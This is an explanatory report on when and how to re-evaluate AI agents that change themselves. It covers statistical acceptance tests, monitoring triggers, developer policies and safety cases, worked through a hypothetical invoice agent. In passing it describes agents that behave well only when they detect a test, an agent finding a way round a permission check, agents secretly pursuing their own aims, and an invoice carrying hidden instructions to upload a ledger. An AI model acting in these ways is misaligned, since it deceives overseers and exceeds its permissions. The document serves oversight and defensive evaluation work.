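Many self-improving agents run the new version on a small set of test questions and keep it if the score went up. But scores depend partly on luck. Suppose the invoice agent rejects 95% of forgeries, a new tool lowers this to 94%, and the company tests each version on 200 forgeries. If the two versions make their mistakes independently, the worse one gets the higher score nearly 30% of the time.

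*PACE* (2026), by the independent researcher ZayxShawn, compares using the rule to testing many hypotheses on one dataset and keeping whatever looks significant. ZayxShawn tested the rule on small language models that revised their own instructions while solving school maths problems. In one experiment, the models' answers varied from run to run and no large improvement was available, but the rule still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. On a separate set of 120 questions, 72% to 100% of these changes did not help, and the smallest model ended up 4.9 percentage points worse.

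A stricter test reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a test has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting a harmful change, and an agent proposes 40 harmful changes. If the results are independent, the chance that the test accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. Most of the invoice agent's tools are presumably harmless, but even ten harmful ones would give about a 40% chance of accepting at least one.

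The company could allow each of the 40 tests only a 0.125% chance of error, which would keep the chance of at least one error at or below 5%. But it would have to know the number of changes in advance, and many real improvements would fail such a strict test.

### Small losses and the fixed baseline

If the company compares each version only with the previous one, losses can accumulate even if every test result is correct, as the earlier example of quarterly tests showed. If it tests every new tool and accepts a loss of up to half a percentage point each time, 40 changes could add up to a loss of 20 points.

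Drug researchers call this bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for diagnostic software, using two measures: the share of sick patients the software detected and the share of healthy patients it cleared. Each new version lost 2.5 percentage points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the test allowed a loss of up to 5 points. Both measures fell from about 79% to 72% when the test compared each version with the last approved one, but by only about one point when it compared each version with the original.

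A fixed baseline therefore limits the total loss to a single tolerance, apart from errors in the tests themselves. It also gives later tests a chance to catch earlier mistakes. If a harmful tool passes by luck, comparing the next version only with the one that added the tool would miss the harm, because both versions include it. A comparison with January's version would miss it only if the tool passed by luck again. If the new version fails that test, the company may wrongly blame the newest tool, but it will know that something is wrong.

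Comparing new versions only with the original can also allow later gains to be lost. In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, the software first rose well above its starting point of about 70%, and later versions alternated between getting worse and getting better. A version compared only with the original could lose much of the improvement and still pass, and the software ended at about 75%. It ended at 80% when each new version had to be acceptable compared with every version approved before it. This policy also prevented most of the decline in the first simulation.

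A test needs more cases when the tolerance is smaller. Suppose the January and June agents reject forgeries equally often but disagree on 4% of them. The company would need about 4,300 forged invoices to have a 50% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the June agent is less than half a percentage point worse. With a tolerance of two percentage points, it would need about 270.

### Testing as a bet

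Testers want to check results as they arrive and stop once the answer is clear. Doing this with a conventional test makes its error rate unreliable, because that rate assumes a sample size fixed in advance, and every extra check gives a useless change another chance to pass. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that stays valid however often testers check it. It works like a bet against the hypothesis that the change brings no improvement.

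PACE applies the idea as follows:

1. Run the old and the new version on the same cases, and ignore every case that both get right or both get wrong.
2. Start with €1 of imaginary money, and bet half of the current amount on the new version in each remaining case. The money grows by half if the new version was right and halves if the old one was.
3. Accept the change as soon as the money reaches €20. If the cases run out first, reject it.

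If the new version is no better, these bets are fair at best, so the expected amount never rises above €1. The chance that the money ever reaches €20 is then at most one in twenty. If it reached €20 more often, a gambler who always stopped there would average more than €1, which is impossible with fair bets. The chance of wrongly accepting the change is therefore at most 5%, even if testers check after every case. Eight wins in a row are enough to accept a change (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6), but with two losses, it takes eleven wins.

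To test whether PACE could detect a real improvement, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction that the agent could remove. The simple rule accepted three or more changes per run on average, and 30% to 42% of them didn't help. PACE accepted only the removal. But a conventional paired test with a fixed number of cases did just as well, so this result supports careful testing more than it supports e-processes in particular. The experiments covered only changes to instructions, in one family of small models, with at most five runs per condition.

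PACE's guarantee applies to each change separately, so it doesn't solve the problem of repeated testing. With 40 useless changes, it allows two wrong acceptances on average.

The betting test can also reject real improvements. When each bet is half the money, a new version has to win about 63% of its disagreements with the old version before the money tends to grow. A version that wins 60% is better than the old one but will usually fail the test.

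PACE also tests the wrong hypothesis for safety. Tool 7 is meant to save time, and the company only needs to know that the tool hasn't weakened the fraud check. PACE would almost always reject the tool, because the agent is no better at spotting forgeries. The company should instead bet against the hypothesis that the agent has become worse than the January version by more than the tolerated amount. An e-process can test this too, but it will need many cases if the tolerance is small.

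### One error budget for every test

Testers can limit the chance of wrongly accepting any change over an agent's lifetime by setting a total error budget and giving each later test a smaller share of it. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) sets the error allowance for test number *k* at 5% divided by *k*(*k* + 1), so the allowances add up to no more than 5%, however many tests there are. With the bets described above, the evidence needed to accept a change rises quickly as the number of tests grows.

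| Test number | Allowed chance of error | Money needed | Wins in a row needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | €40 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.83% | €120 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.045% | €2,200 | 19 |
| 40 | 0.003% | €32,800 | 26 |

Failed tests also use up the budget, so an agent that proposes many useless tools makes it harder for later good ones to pass. Wu and colleagues calculated this effect for a modest improvement and at most 512 observations. Their test would accept the improvement 28.7% of the time with a 5% error allowance, but only 4.6% of the time with the smaller allowance for the tenth test. No test could accept it more than 14.6% of the time with that smaller allowance.

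The guarantee holds only if the agent cannot change the test or the record of the budget, and the company installs the same version it tested. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that this kind of error control also requires the cases to keep coming from the same population, which would not be true if fraudsters changed their methods. The guarantee limits how likely a wrong acceptance is, but not how much damage it could do.

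In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) builds this kind of test into a larger system at JPMorgan Chase. The model stays fixed, and the system can change only the harness and a small component that chooses between strategy instructions. Each decision produces a certificate, an audit record of the outcome, the error budget spent and the measurements used. To judge a harness edit, the system runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and calculates a lower bound on the gain. It then subtracts an allowance for how the edit may change the agent's future data.

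The error budget covers an unlimited number of edits, as long as each test is valid. But Sengupta acknowledges that nobody has proved the parts still work together when an agent generates the data it is judged on. The size of the allowance also depends on a number that the operator has to assume. The test can tolerate a small loss compared with the previous version, so losses could add up over successive edits.

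The experiments provide little evidence of how well the test for harness edits works. The main runs, on 52 programming problems, left it out because a round took about 90 minutes, compared with about 7 for the rest of the system. When it ran alone, it accepted no edits. That run solved 36 problems and the control run solved 29, although both used effectively the same configuration. Chance therefore produced a difference of seven problems, more than the five-problem gain credited to the full system with the same model.

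*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule under which the gain on tasks the agent used to fail must exceed the largest loss allowed on tasks it used to do well, plus a margin for measurement error. Suppose the agent fails 10% of its tasks, and the rule allows an average change of one point on the rest. That change could lower the overall score by 0.9 points, so the gain on failed tasks must add more than 0.9 points, before the margin is included.

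Under this rule, the guaranteed gains add up over a run with high probability. But testers need fresh reference data after each accepted change, and the rule stops working near a perfect score, because the remaining gains are too small to outweigh the allowed loss. Cai and colleagues describe another rule that uses each change's actual losses and can continue past that point, but confirming gains can require more and more testing as they shrink.

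A guarantee about the average score also doesn't rule out a serious loss of safety. If one invoice in a thousand is forged, an agent that stops rejecting forgeries loses only 0.1 points on average, which it could easily make up by reading ordinary invoices better. The company therefore needs a separate test for each safety claim, and these tests must share the error budget.

### An acceptance test in a simulated credit pipeline

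Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, tested an acceptance rule on a simulated system that screens the owners of companies for a lender. The system either flags a case for review or clears it. Partway through each run, a supervisor reinterprets the rules so that fewer cases need a flag, and the system has to adapt. A search program proposes changes to the harness, and a change must meet two conditions:

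- It significantly reduces the kind of error that prompted it.
- It turns no more than 0.5% of the deployed version's correct answers into wrong ones.

Over 90 runs, the rule admitted 144 of 7,449 proposed changes, and none of the 144 increased errors on held-out data. For comparison, Akhtyamov replaced the rule with one that accepted any change that reduced the errors visible in recent cases. The replacement rule admitted 550 changes, of which 309 were harmful. In 49 of the 90 runs, the system ended up missing more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged.

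The simpler rule failed because analysts reviewed every flagged case but only 5% of cleared ones, so they saw nearly all the false alarms and few of the misses. A change that made the system flag fewer cases therefore looked like an improvement. The invoice company could make the same mistake if staff investigated every invoice the agent marked as suspicious but rarely checked the others.

One rejected change was an instruction for the system to stop treating an official designation as a reason to flag someone. On past cases, this removed 287 false alarms and added only 4, so it met the first condition. But it also turned 864 of 6,696 correct answers (12.9%) into wrong ones, so it failed the second.

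The rule also blocked some good changes. In the hardest structural case, the system had to replace its whole method of calculating ownership, and the rule blocked the correct replacement in 5 of 10 runs. The simulation included random errors in 2% of cases, and a change this large exposed enough answers to those errors to exceed the 0.5% limit. With a 1% limit, the system recovered in all 10 runs and still admitted no harmful changes. But the limit applies separately to each change, which is compared with the deployed version, so doubling the limit also doubles the loss that could build up over successive changes.

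A further test showed that the rule depends on having correct answers to compare against. When the past cases kept their old labels, the rule rejected all 8,490 proposed changes, including the exactly correct one 470 times. Someone had to write down the new interpretation and relabel the past cases before the system could adapt.

The experiment used no language model, either as the screening agent or to propose changes, and the correct replacement was already in the system's library. An agent that writes its own code could propose far stranger changes, and nobody knows whether the rule would handle those equally well. The finding of no harmful changes is also weaker than it sounds, because the held-out cases came from the same history as the test cases and followed the same labelling rule. A change that passed on one set would almost always pass on the other. The comparison with the simpler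 rule is more informative.

### What a clean test shows about rare harms

Suppose the invoice agent leaks nothing in 300 trials. If its true leak rate were 1%, it would still have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of passing all 300. The test therefore shows only that the rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. If the agent handles 2,000 invoices a month, a 1% rate would mean 20 monthly leaks.

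As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure support an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the failure rate. To show that fewer than one invoice in 10,000 causes a leak, the company would need about 30,000 trials without a leak, and it would have to start again after any change that affected the claim. Comparing versions doesn't help much either. If the old and new versions give different results once in 1,000 cases, the eight wins that PACE needs would take about 8,000 cases, even if the new version won every time they differed.

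These calculations also assume that the trials resemble real use and are independent, that the system stays the same, and that testers can recognise a failure. Zhao (2026) warns in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that 2,000 related observations can contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones. For example, the company learns much less from 300 versions of one forged invoice than from 300 unrelated forgeries.

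Testers can use their trials more efficiently by including more of the cases likely to cause failures, then correcting for how often those cases occur in real use. This works only for known risks, because testers can't include a kind of failure nobody has thought of. Attackers look for whatever works, so the past frequency of an attack may be a poor guide to its future frequency. For very rare and serious harms, the company should rely mainly on barriers outside the model, such as sandboxes, because no practical number of trials will show that the agent is safe enough without them.

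### Whether safe operation by earlier versions counts

By June, the invoice agent might have processed 20,000 invoices without a known leak. If all of them counted as trials of the present agent, the company could claim a leak rate below about 0.015%. But the agent changed forty times in that period, so each version processed only about 490 invoices on average. If the newest version has processed that many, the company can only claim a leak rate below about 0.6% for it.

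Engineers call an argument from past use a proven-in-use argument, and they set demanding conditions for it. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) cites a recommendation that systems at the two highest safety levels have a million hours of operation, at least two years of experience with different equipment, and detailed records of even minor changes. A single agent running day and night would need 114 years to accumulate a million hours. A developer with thousands of copies in use could do so in weeks, but the copies would soon have different tools.

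How much the earlier invoices count as evidence depends on the claim. They can't show whether the agent will leak the ledger, because it couldn't read the ledger until April. They may still be strong evidence about whether it adds up totals correctly, if no later tool or memory affects how it does so. The company could use change impact analysis to decide which part of the record still applies to each claim, but it can rarely be certain that a change had no effect.

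Even a small chance that a change made an agent less reliable can matter more than a long record from earlier versions. Suppose the old versions' record shows a leak rate of 0.01%, and the company thinks there is a 10% chance that some later change raised the rate to 1%. The expected rate is then 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 1%, or about 0.11%. Even if the old versions had never leaked anything in a million invoices, it would still be about 0.1%. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) likewise argues that, for engineered systems in general, uncertainty about the effect of a change often outweighs the information from the old system. It recommends asking experts how much the change may have altered reliability, because just adding new data to the old makes the estimate look more certain than it is.

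For a similar reason, the safe record of other copies is weak evidence that a particular copy is safe. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) followed trading agents that kept what they learned, and found that losses of earlier abilities were concentrated in a minority of runs. For the method with the largest losses, the average loss in the worst tenth of cases was about ten times the overall average, both measured relative to an agent that kept nothing. Most copies of an agent could therefore work well for months while a few got much worse.

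The company can make better use of the earlier invoices by running the current agent on them in an isolated environment where it can't send files or make payments. The results would then be evidence about the agent as it is now, including its new tools and memories. Staff would need to remove anything the agent had saved about those invoices so that it couldn't look up the answers. They should also add recent forgeries.

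## Calendar, event and monitoring triggers for AI systems

An acceptance test runs when someone proposes a change, such as keeping a new tool. But the invoice agent can become less safe even when nobody proposes a change, because it saves memories every day, the supplier of its model may release a new version, and fraudsters change their methods. The company therefore also needs triggers, which are dates, events or measured values at which someone must re-evaluate the agent.

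### Dates, events and measured limits

A calendar trigger calls for re-evaluation at fixed intervals. Its main advantage is that it works even if nobody has noticed a change. But the agent can change a great deal between evaluations. If the company evaluated the invoice agent in January and planned the next evaluation for July, the agent could send out the ledger for about three months before anyone checked. An agent's safety can also collapse between evaluations, as one of the memory experiments showed.

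A shorter interval reduces this risk but may lead to worse tests. The AI developer Anthropic originally evaluated its models every three months. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) reports that it once finished three days late. It also reports that it extended the interval to six months in October 2024 to avoid rushed work, after finding that the shorter interval made teams favour frequent evaluations over thorough ones.

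An event trigger is a named occurrence, such as a new permission, a new model or a security incident, that prompts an evaluation. It works at the right time only if the event is on the list and somebody sees it happen. A rule about new permissions would have caught the invoice agent's tools 18 and 23, but not tool 31, which needed no new permission. If the company had added "the agent keeps a new tool" to the list, it would have had to evaluate the agent forty times by June.

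Some events are also hard for the company to see. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many AI applications depend on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice. The invoice company could therefore be running a different agent from the one it tested, even if it had frozen every tool.

A monitoring trigger requires re-evaluation when a measured indicator crosses a limit. It can reveal a gradual decline that no single event would explain. But it misses anything the indicator doesn't measure, and people may disagree about whether a limit has been crossed. METR, a research organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, gives an example in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's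 July models were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold already. METR had access to extensive non-public data, so more openness alone may not settle such questions.

A company may also prefer not to find that it has crossed a limit. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this as one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its safety policy in February 2026. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it.

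A developer can treat a model as over the limit unless the evidence rules that out. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes such a case from August, when the company concluded, after several days of evaluations and assessments by experts, that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in an upcoming model called Astra. This approach will produce some false alarms, but it stops developers from using uncertainty as a reason to do nothing.

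### What developers have committed to

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy on when to assess their models for catastrophic risks.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version from July, combines a calendar trigger with event triggers. The company publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, such as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August. These reports cover all the models it has released and some that it uses only internally. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis in two situations:

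- It releases a model that is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.
- It determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those models. It then has 30 days to publish.

Both events concern models, so a tool that a customer's agent writes after release would not trigger a new analysis, although Anthropic could consider such tools in its next regular report.

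An earlier version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), came closer to counting them. It required comprehensive testing of a new or existing model after either a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, or six months' worth of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of getting more out of the model. These improvements included better prompts and agent scaffolding, a term that covers much of the harness.

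A growing tool store would fit that category fairly well. Anthropic counted the improvements in months because it had no good way to measure their effect, so the rule was in effect a calendar trigger for harness changes. The current policy no longer includes this rule. Anthropic's main argument for rewriting the policy was that one developer cannot keep the overall risk low if its competitors don't take similar precautions. That explains why it withdrew some promises about safeguards, but not why it stopped counting harness improvements. The regular reports partly fill the gap, because they cover released models whether or not the models have changed.

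OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has broader event triggers. It applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks the company's existing safeguards report doesn't address. One example is an agent that substantially advances the frontier of capability, even if only OpenAI's staff use it. Another is a significant change in how the company deploys an existing model, such as a major new feature that means the old reports no longer reasonably apply.

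A tool gained after release could therefore count in principle, but only if it contributed to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The invoice agent's uploader would fall far below that threshold.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, calls for a further risk assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. The first edition, from 2024, aimed for new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind has replaced numerical triggers with judgement. A tool that an agent writes for itself doesn't create a new version of the model, so it probably wouldn't trigger another assessment.

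Developers can reasonably defend leaving out their customers' tools, because they try to allow for such tools in advance by testing each model with the best harness they have. OpenAI also treats any single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do. This approach makes sense for general abilities such as finding software flaws. But no test at OpenAI or Anthropic could show what happens when the invoice company's staff give the agent an account on a supplier's website, so only the company can set a trigger for that.

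### What the law requires

Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show they meet the AI Act's duties for such models. The code's safety chapter covers the most capable models and requires a report on each. The rules for updating this report are separate from the Act's rules on substantial modification, which apply to high-risk systems. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require developers to publish information about their most capable models.

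| Rule | What calls for a new or updated report | Whether an agent's later tools count |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The developer has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds | They can, because the code gives access to additional tools as an example of a relevant change |
| SB 53 | The developer releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one | Unclear, because each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides what is substantial |
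| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Unclear for the same reason |

Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies the European code, OpenAI would update a report if, for example, further training materially changed a model's capabilities, a serious incident occurred, or the model's integration into OpenAI's own systems materially increased risk. A customer's tool store is not obviously part of OpenAI's systems, so the company might not treat it as a reason for an update.

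For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether an update is needed. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. Between full assessments, it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe a model's risks have changed.

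The state laws also have calendar and incident triggers. Williams and Freund mention SB 53's quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, which cover the developer's internal use of its models. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. However, a developer could file these reports on time without re-evaluating anything.

These rules do not apply to the invoice company, which only uses a model that someone else developed. But the company could copy OpenAI's practice of recording, when it accepts a model's risks, the foreseeable conditions that might invalidate its justification. The invoice company could have written in January that its claim about data would lapse as soon as any tool could send a file outside the company. Staff would then have had an event trigger in March and would not have had to judge whether tool 18 was significant.

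### Safety cases that update as the system changes

A written condition helps only if somebody checks it. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Carlan and colleagues, 2024) proposes automating part of this checking with methods from the self-driving car industry. Its central idea is the safety performance indicator, a measurement that has a limit and is tied to a particular claim in the safety case. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, recommends such indicators.

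An ordinary performance dashboard might show that an agent's error rate has risen from 2% to 4% without anyone knowing whether this matters. With a safety performance indicator, engineers decide beforehand which claim the error rate supports and at what value the support fails. The system works roughly as follows:

1. Engineers write the safety case in a form that software can read, linking each claim to its evidence.
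2. They attach indicators and limits to the claims that could become false after release.
3. The software checks the links when new measurements arrive or someone changes the system. If the support for a claim has changed, it flags that claim and the claims that depend on it.
4. People investigate and decide whether to correct the argument, restrict the system or test it again.

This automates some of the routine work in change impact analysis, but the software can only follow links that somebody has recorded. If the invoice company had never linked the approval screen to the claim about human review, the software would not flag that claim when tool 31 began to show fifty payments at once.

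Carlan and colleagues demonstrated the system on a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyberattack capabilities. The model's scores on hacking tasks support the claim that it can't carry out a serious attack. If a new score exceeded the limit, the software would flag the claim and the safety team would have to respond. The demonstration shows how to connect measurements to an argument, but it doesn't show how often the indicators would catch a real problem in time. Carlan and colleagues stress that the initial argument still has to be correct, especially when the possible harm is severe.

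Lee and colleagues developed the idea further in January 2026. Their library of reusable arguments includes a continuous evolution pattern for systems that their owners update and redeploy. They propose linking claims to live measurements and having a government body or accredited third party check whether the safeguards remain effective over time. This outside check would reduce developers' temptation to set generous limits or explain away bad readings.

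They also apply their approach to a real AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts. They present the case as a practical illustration, not as a measurement of whether live indicators catch failures.

A later trial used an invented company. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, imagined a robotics firm that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. They played through the decision to deploy it, with the risk that the agent might secretly pursue its own aims. Their analysis raised three difficulties with timing:

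- Time passes between detecting a problem and responding to it.
- The agent's capabilities may grow during the period that a safety claim covers.
- The agent's code may already be in products that the firm has shipped.

All three matter for the invoice agent. Staff may notice a leak only after the file has gone, the agent may write new tools before the next evaluation, and switching off tool 31 does not recover payments it has already helped release.

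Barrett and colleagues also found that businesses would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which they could build into their own safety cases, but that frontier developers don't currently provide one. Without it, the invoice company may not know which of the developer's assumptions its indicators should track.

### Two indicators for the invoice agent

The company could begin with one indicator for leaks and one for fraud. Suppose it has decided that only order confirmations may leave the company. Suppose also that the January agent accepted 2% of forged invoices.

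| | Forbidden uploads | Accepted forgeries |
|---|---|---|
| What the company measures | Files sent outside that are not order confirmations | Forged test invoices that the agent accepts, out of 50 a week |
| Claim it guards | Company data cannot leave, except for order confirmations | The agent refuses fraudulent requests |
| Expected value in January | 0 | 1 |
| Limit | 1 | 4 in one week |
| Response | Close the account and inspect all the tools together | Repeat the full forged-invoice test, with and without the agent's stored memories and tools |

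For the first indicator, a program outside the agent should inspect each file and compare it with the company's order records. It should count any file it can't read, such as an encrypted archive, as forbidden. The agent must not be able to edit the program or its log. Barrett and colleagues note that attacks on the assurance system can create a risk. An agent could also damage a log by accident, for instance by using a tool that cleans up old files.

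The limit is one because a single copy of the ledger could do serious damage. The indicator would still miss some leaks. For example, if the agent copied bank details into the comments field of a genuine order confirmation, a check that only compares order numbers would pass the file.

The second indicator needs a higher limit because even the January agent sometimes accepted a forgery. If the alarm goes off at four or more acceptances out of fifty, an agent that still accepts 2% of forgeries will cause a false alarm in about 1.8% of weeks, or roughly once a year. If the rate rises to 10%, the alarm has a 75% chance of going off in any given week. If the rate rises only to 5%, that chance is about 24%, and the alarm would take about four weeks on average.

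With a limit of three, the company would detect the smaller rise in about two weeks but have about four false alarms a year. The better choice depends on how much a full test costs and how much money the company could lose in the extra two weeks. The company should set the limit before seeing the results, since it will be tempted to raise the limit after an inconvenient alarm.

Fifty test invoices a week would add about 11% to the workload of an agent that normally handles 2,000 invoices a month. The payment system has to discard the test invoices before any money moves. Staff also need to vary them and clear them from the agent's memory so that it doesn't learn to recognise them.

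### Whether monitoring can replace re-evaluation

With good indicators in place, the company might question whether it ever needs to repeat the January evaluation. An evaluation tests one version of the agent on invented cases, while monitoring covers the current version doing its real work. Monitoring can also reveal problems no tester thought of, and it runs every day at little extra cost.

Monitoring might also catch an agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test, since the agent has less reason to suspect one during ordinary work. Anthropic declines to guarantee that it can always show its models to be safe from sabotage, partly because AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

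The main problem with monitoring is that it shows what the agent has done and may not show what it has become able to do. The count of forbidden uploads would be zero in January and, if all went well, in April too. But by April the agent could send out the ledger, so the claim that data cannot leave would no longer be true.

The agent may not have encountered the situation that would lead it to use the new ability. For example, a supplier's invoice might contain hidden instructions to upload the ledger. If no such invoice arrived in April, normal uploads that month are very weak evidence of how the agent would respond to one. An evaluator can test this by sending such an invoice to a copy of the agent in an isolated environment.

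If the limit is one, the indicator crosses it only after the first forbidden file has left. The company could reduce the damage by making the program check each file before releasing it. The program would then be a barrier as well as an indicator, and someone would have to test whether the agent could get around it.

A defender of monitoring could answer that the company should measure the agent's abilities directly. A program could track what the agent can reach and raise an alarm whenever the agent gains a new route out of the company. The alarm would have gone off in March and again in April.

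This reply works well for abilities that come from permissions, because the company can read those from a list. It works less well for skills, because a list of permissions won't show whether the agent has learned, for example, to write a more convincing explanation for a false payment. To find that out, someone has to evaluate the agent on that task.

How much the company can rely on monitoring therefore depends on the claim. If the agent occasionally pays a small invoice twice, staff can see the error in the accounts and recover the money, so an indicator may be enough. The agent also receives forged test invoices every week, so several months of good results would justify a longer interval between full fraud tests. The company would still need to carry out the inspection when staff next give the agent access to something new, even after several months without a forbidden upload.

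## Criteria for re-evaluating an agent that writes its own tools

Acceptance tests, dates, event lists and indicators each miss some important changes, so an operator needs several criteria and a rule for what to do when a change meets one of them. In 2026, researchers began to propose such rules for agents that change themselves.

### What researchers have proposed

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, distinguish four things an evaluator can assess:

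- a state, which is the agent as it stands on one day
- an update, meaning the difference that one accepted change makes on the same test
- a trajectory, or how safety develops over many updates
- a lineage, which includes everything derived from an earlier tool, memory or model

An evaluation before release covers only the agent's state at that time. The lineage of a later change matters when someone tries to undo it, because the change may have been passed on to other models. In one example, a coding agent finds a way round a permission check, saves it as a skill and gets a high score for the task. If someone later trains a model on records of that work, the new model may learn the workaround too. Deleting the skill would not remove the behaviour from the new model.

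An agent can also become less safe when it uses old information in a new way. Chen and colleagues give the example of advice to choose the fastest option even if it costs more. On a web page, the advice is only a claim the agent has read. If the agent saves it as a user's preference, it can influence later tasks, and if the agent makes it part of a workflow, it can affect purchases. The words stay the same, so comparing the texts wouldn't reveal the change. Chen and colleagues therefore want a safety check whenever stored information gets a more lasting, more general or more active role. Success on one task shows that the information was useful there, but doesn't justify using it more widely.

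*Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) proposes attaching assumptions to each claim and recognising the events that invalidate them, such as a new model or a changed tool permission. "Invalidation latency" is the time an organisation takes to notice that its evidence no longer applies.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the most explicit triggers for re-evaluation. Each piece of evidence gets a record of the exact configuration tested, a review date, and the components the evidence depends on. When someone changes a component, the required response depends on the size of the change and on how much the evidence relies on that component.

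| Size of the change | If the component is critical to the evidence | If it is relevant | If it is peripheral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A person confirms that the evidence still holds | Only record the change | Only record the change |
| Minor | Repeat the test | A person confirms that the evidence still holds | Only record the change |
| Major | Stop relying on the evidence | Repeat the test | A person confirms that the evidence still holds |

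Until someone repeats a test, its old result can support the agent's existing permissions up to a deadline, but it can't support new ones. Srivastava applies the table to a hypothetical agent that issues refunds. A major change of model invalidates the evidence about refunds over the limit, but not the result of a drill that tests how quickly problems are detected, because that drill doesn't depend on the model.

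*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) focuses on what an agent may do until it is re-evaluated. If evaluators tested a trading agent in calm markets and the market then crashes, their results are still genuine but no longer cover the current conditions. The agent therefore loses some permissions, even though nobody has changed it. The system also rejects orders it authorised earlier but has not yet carried out. A newly learned skill requires reassessment only if it affects something the permissions relied on.

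The proposals differ in strictness. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes the strictest option, under which any changed byte requires fresh authorisation, so an agent that saves memories every day would need approval every day. Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, instead has the user decide in advance which changes leave a permission valid and set a limit on the agent's effects. For robots, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) suggests targeted tests after minor changes and re-evaluation of the system after changes to, for example, its physical authority.

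Despite these differences, the proposals broadly agree that evidence applies only to a particular version under particular conditions, and that an agent should not be able to widen its own authority. Most also limit retesting to the tests that a change affects.

None of these papers shows that its triggers would catch harmful changes in an agent that writes tools for months of real work. Srivastava proposes seven hypotheses to test, including whether teams can keep the records without too much overhead, but reports no results. Dykstra concedes that the mechanisms for detecting invalidation and finding the affected claims "remain largely unspecified". Shajari's experiments with a simulated broker showed that the software followed its rules, for example by rejecting outdated orders, but not that the rules prevent harm.

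### A decision procedure

The following procedure combines these proposals with rules from older industries. It is not an established standard, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

Before deployment, the company saves a complete copy of the agent, including its memories and permissions, and records the evidence, assumptions and expiry date for each safety claim. It also agrees with its evaluators on forbidden results, the range of permitted changes, and the limits in the table below.

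Full re-evaluation follows if most of the old evidence no longer applies, an idea taken from aviation's "substantial" changes. Otherwise, the company re-evaluates only the affected claims, and does so when any one of these criteria is met:

| Criterion | Source of the idea | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| An assumption of the safety case fails | Aviation's test of certification assumptions | A reviewer no longer sees one payment before each click |
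| A forbidden combination becomes reachable | Spera's closure of a set of capabilities | The agent can read the ledger and post it outside |
| A change falls outside the approved range | Change control plans for medical devices | The agent needs a new permission |
| The total since the baseline passes a limit | Aviation's Changed Product Rule | The agent works unattended for over three hours, compared with two in January |
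| An indicator crosses its limit | Safety performance indicators for self-driving cars | The agent accepts at least 4 of 50 forged test invoices in a week |
| The evidence reaches its expiry date | Calendar triggers, applied to each result separately | Six months have passed since the test |

The company has to define "most of the evidence" in advance. A simple definition would be that more than half of the January results need new tests. Switching to a new model would usually meet that threshold, because nearly every claim about how the agent will behave depends on the model.

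Expiry dates are also hard to set. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask developers to justify how long a safety case stays valid. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) shows how to base the interval on measurements. At one firm, after about five weeks without a new evaluation or a software release, uncertainty about the agent's performance was as large as the effect of the firm's biggest release. This estimate came from only fourteen rounds of evaluation, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 21 weeks. The invoice company has no such data in January, so its six months are a guess, which it should revise once it has measured how quickly its agent changes.

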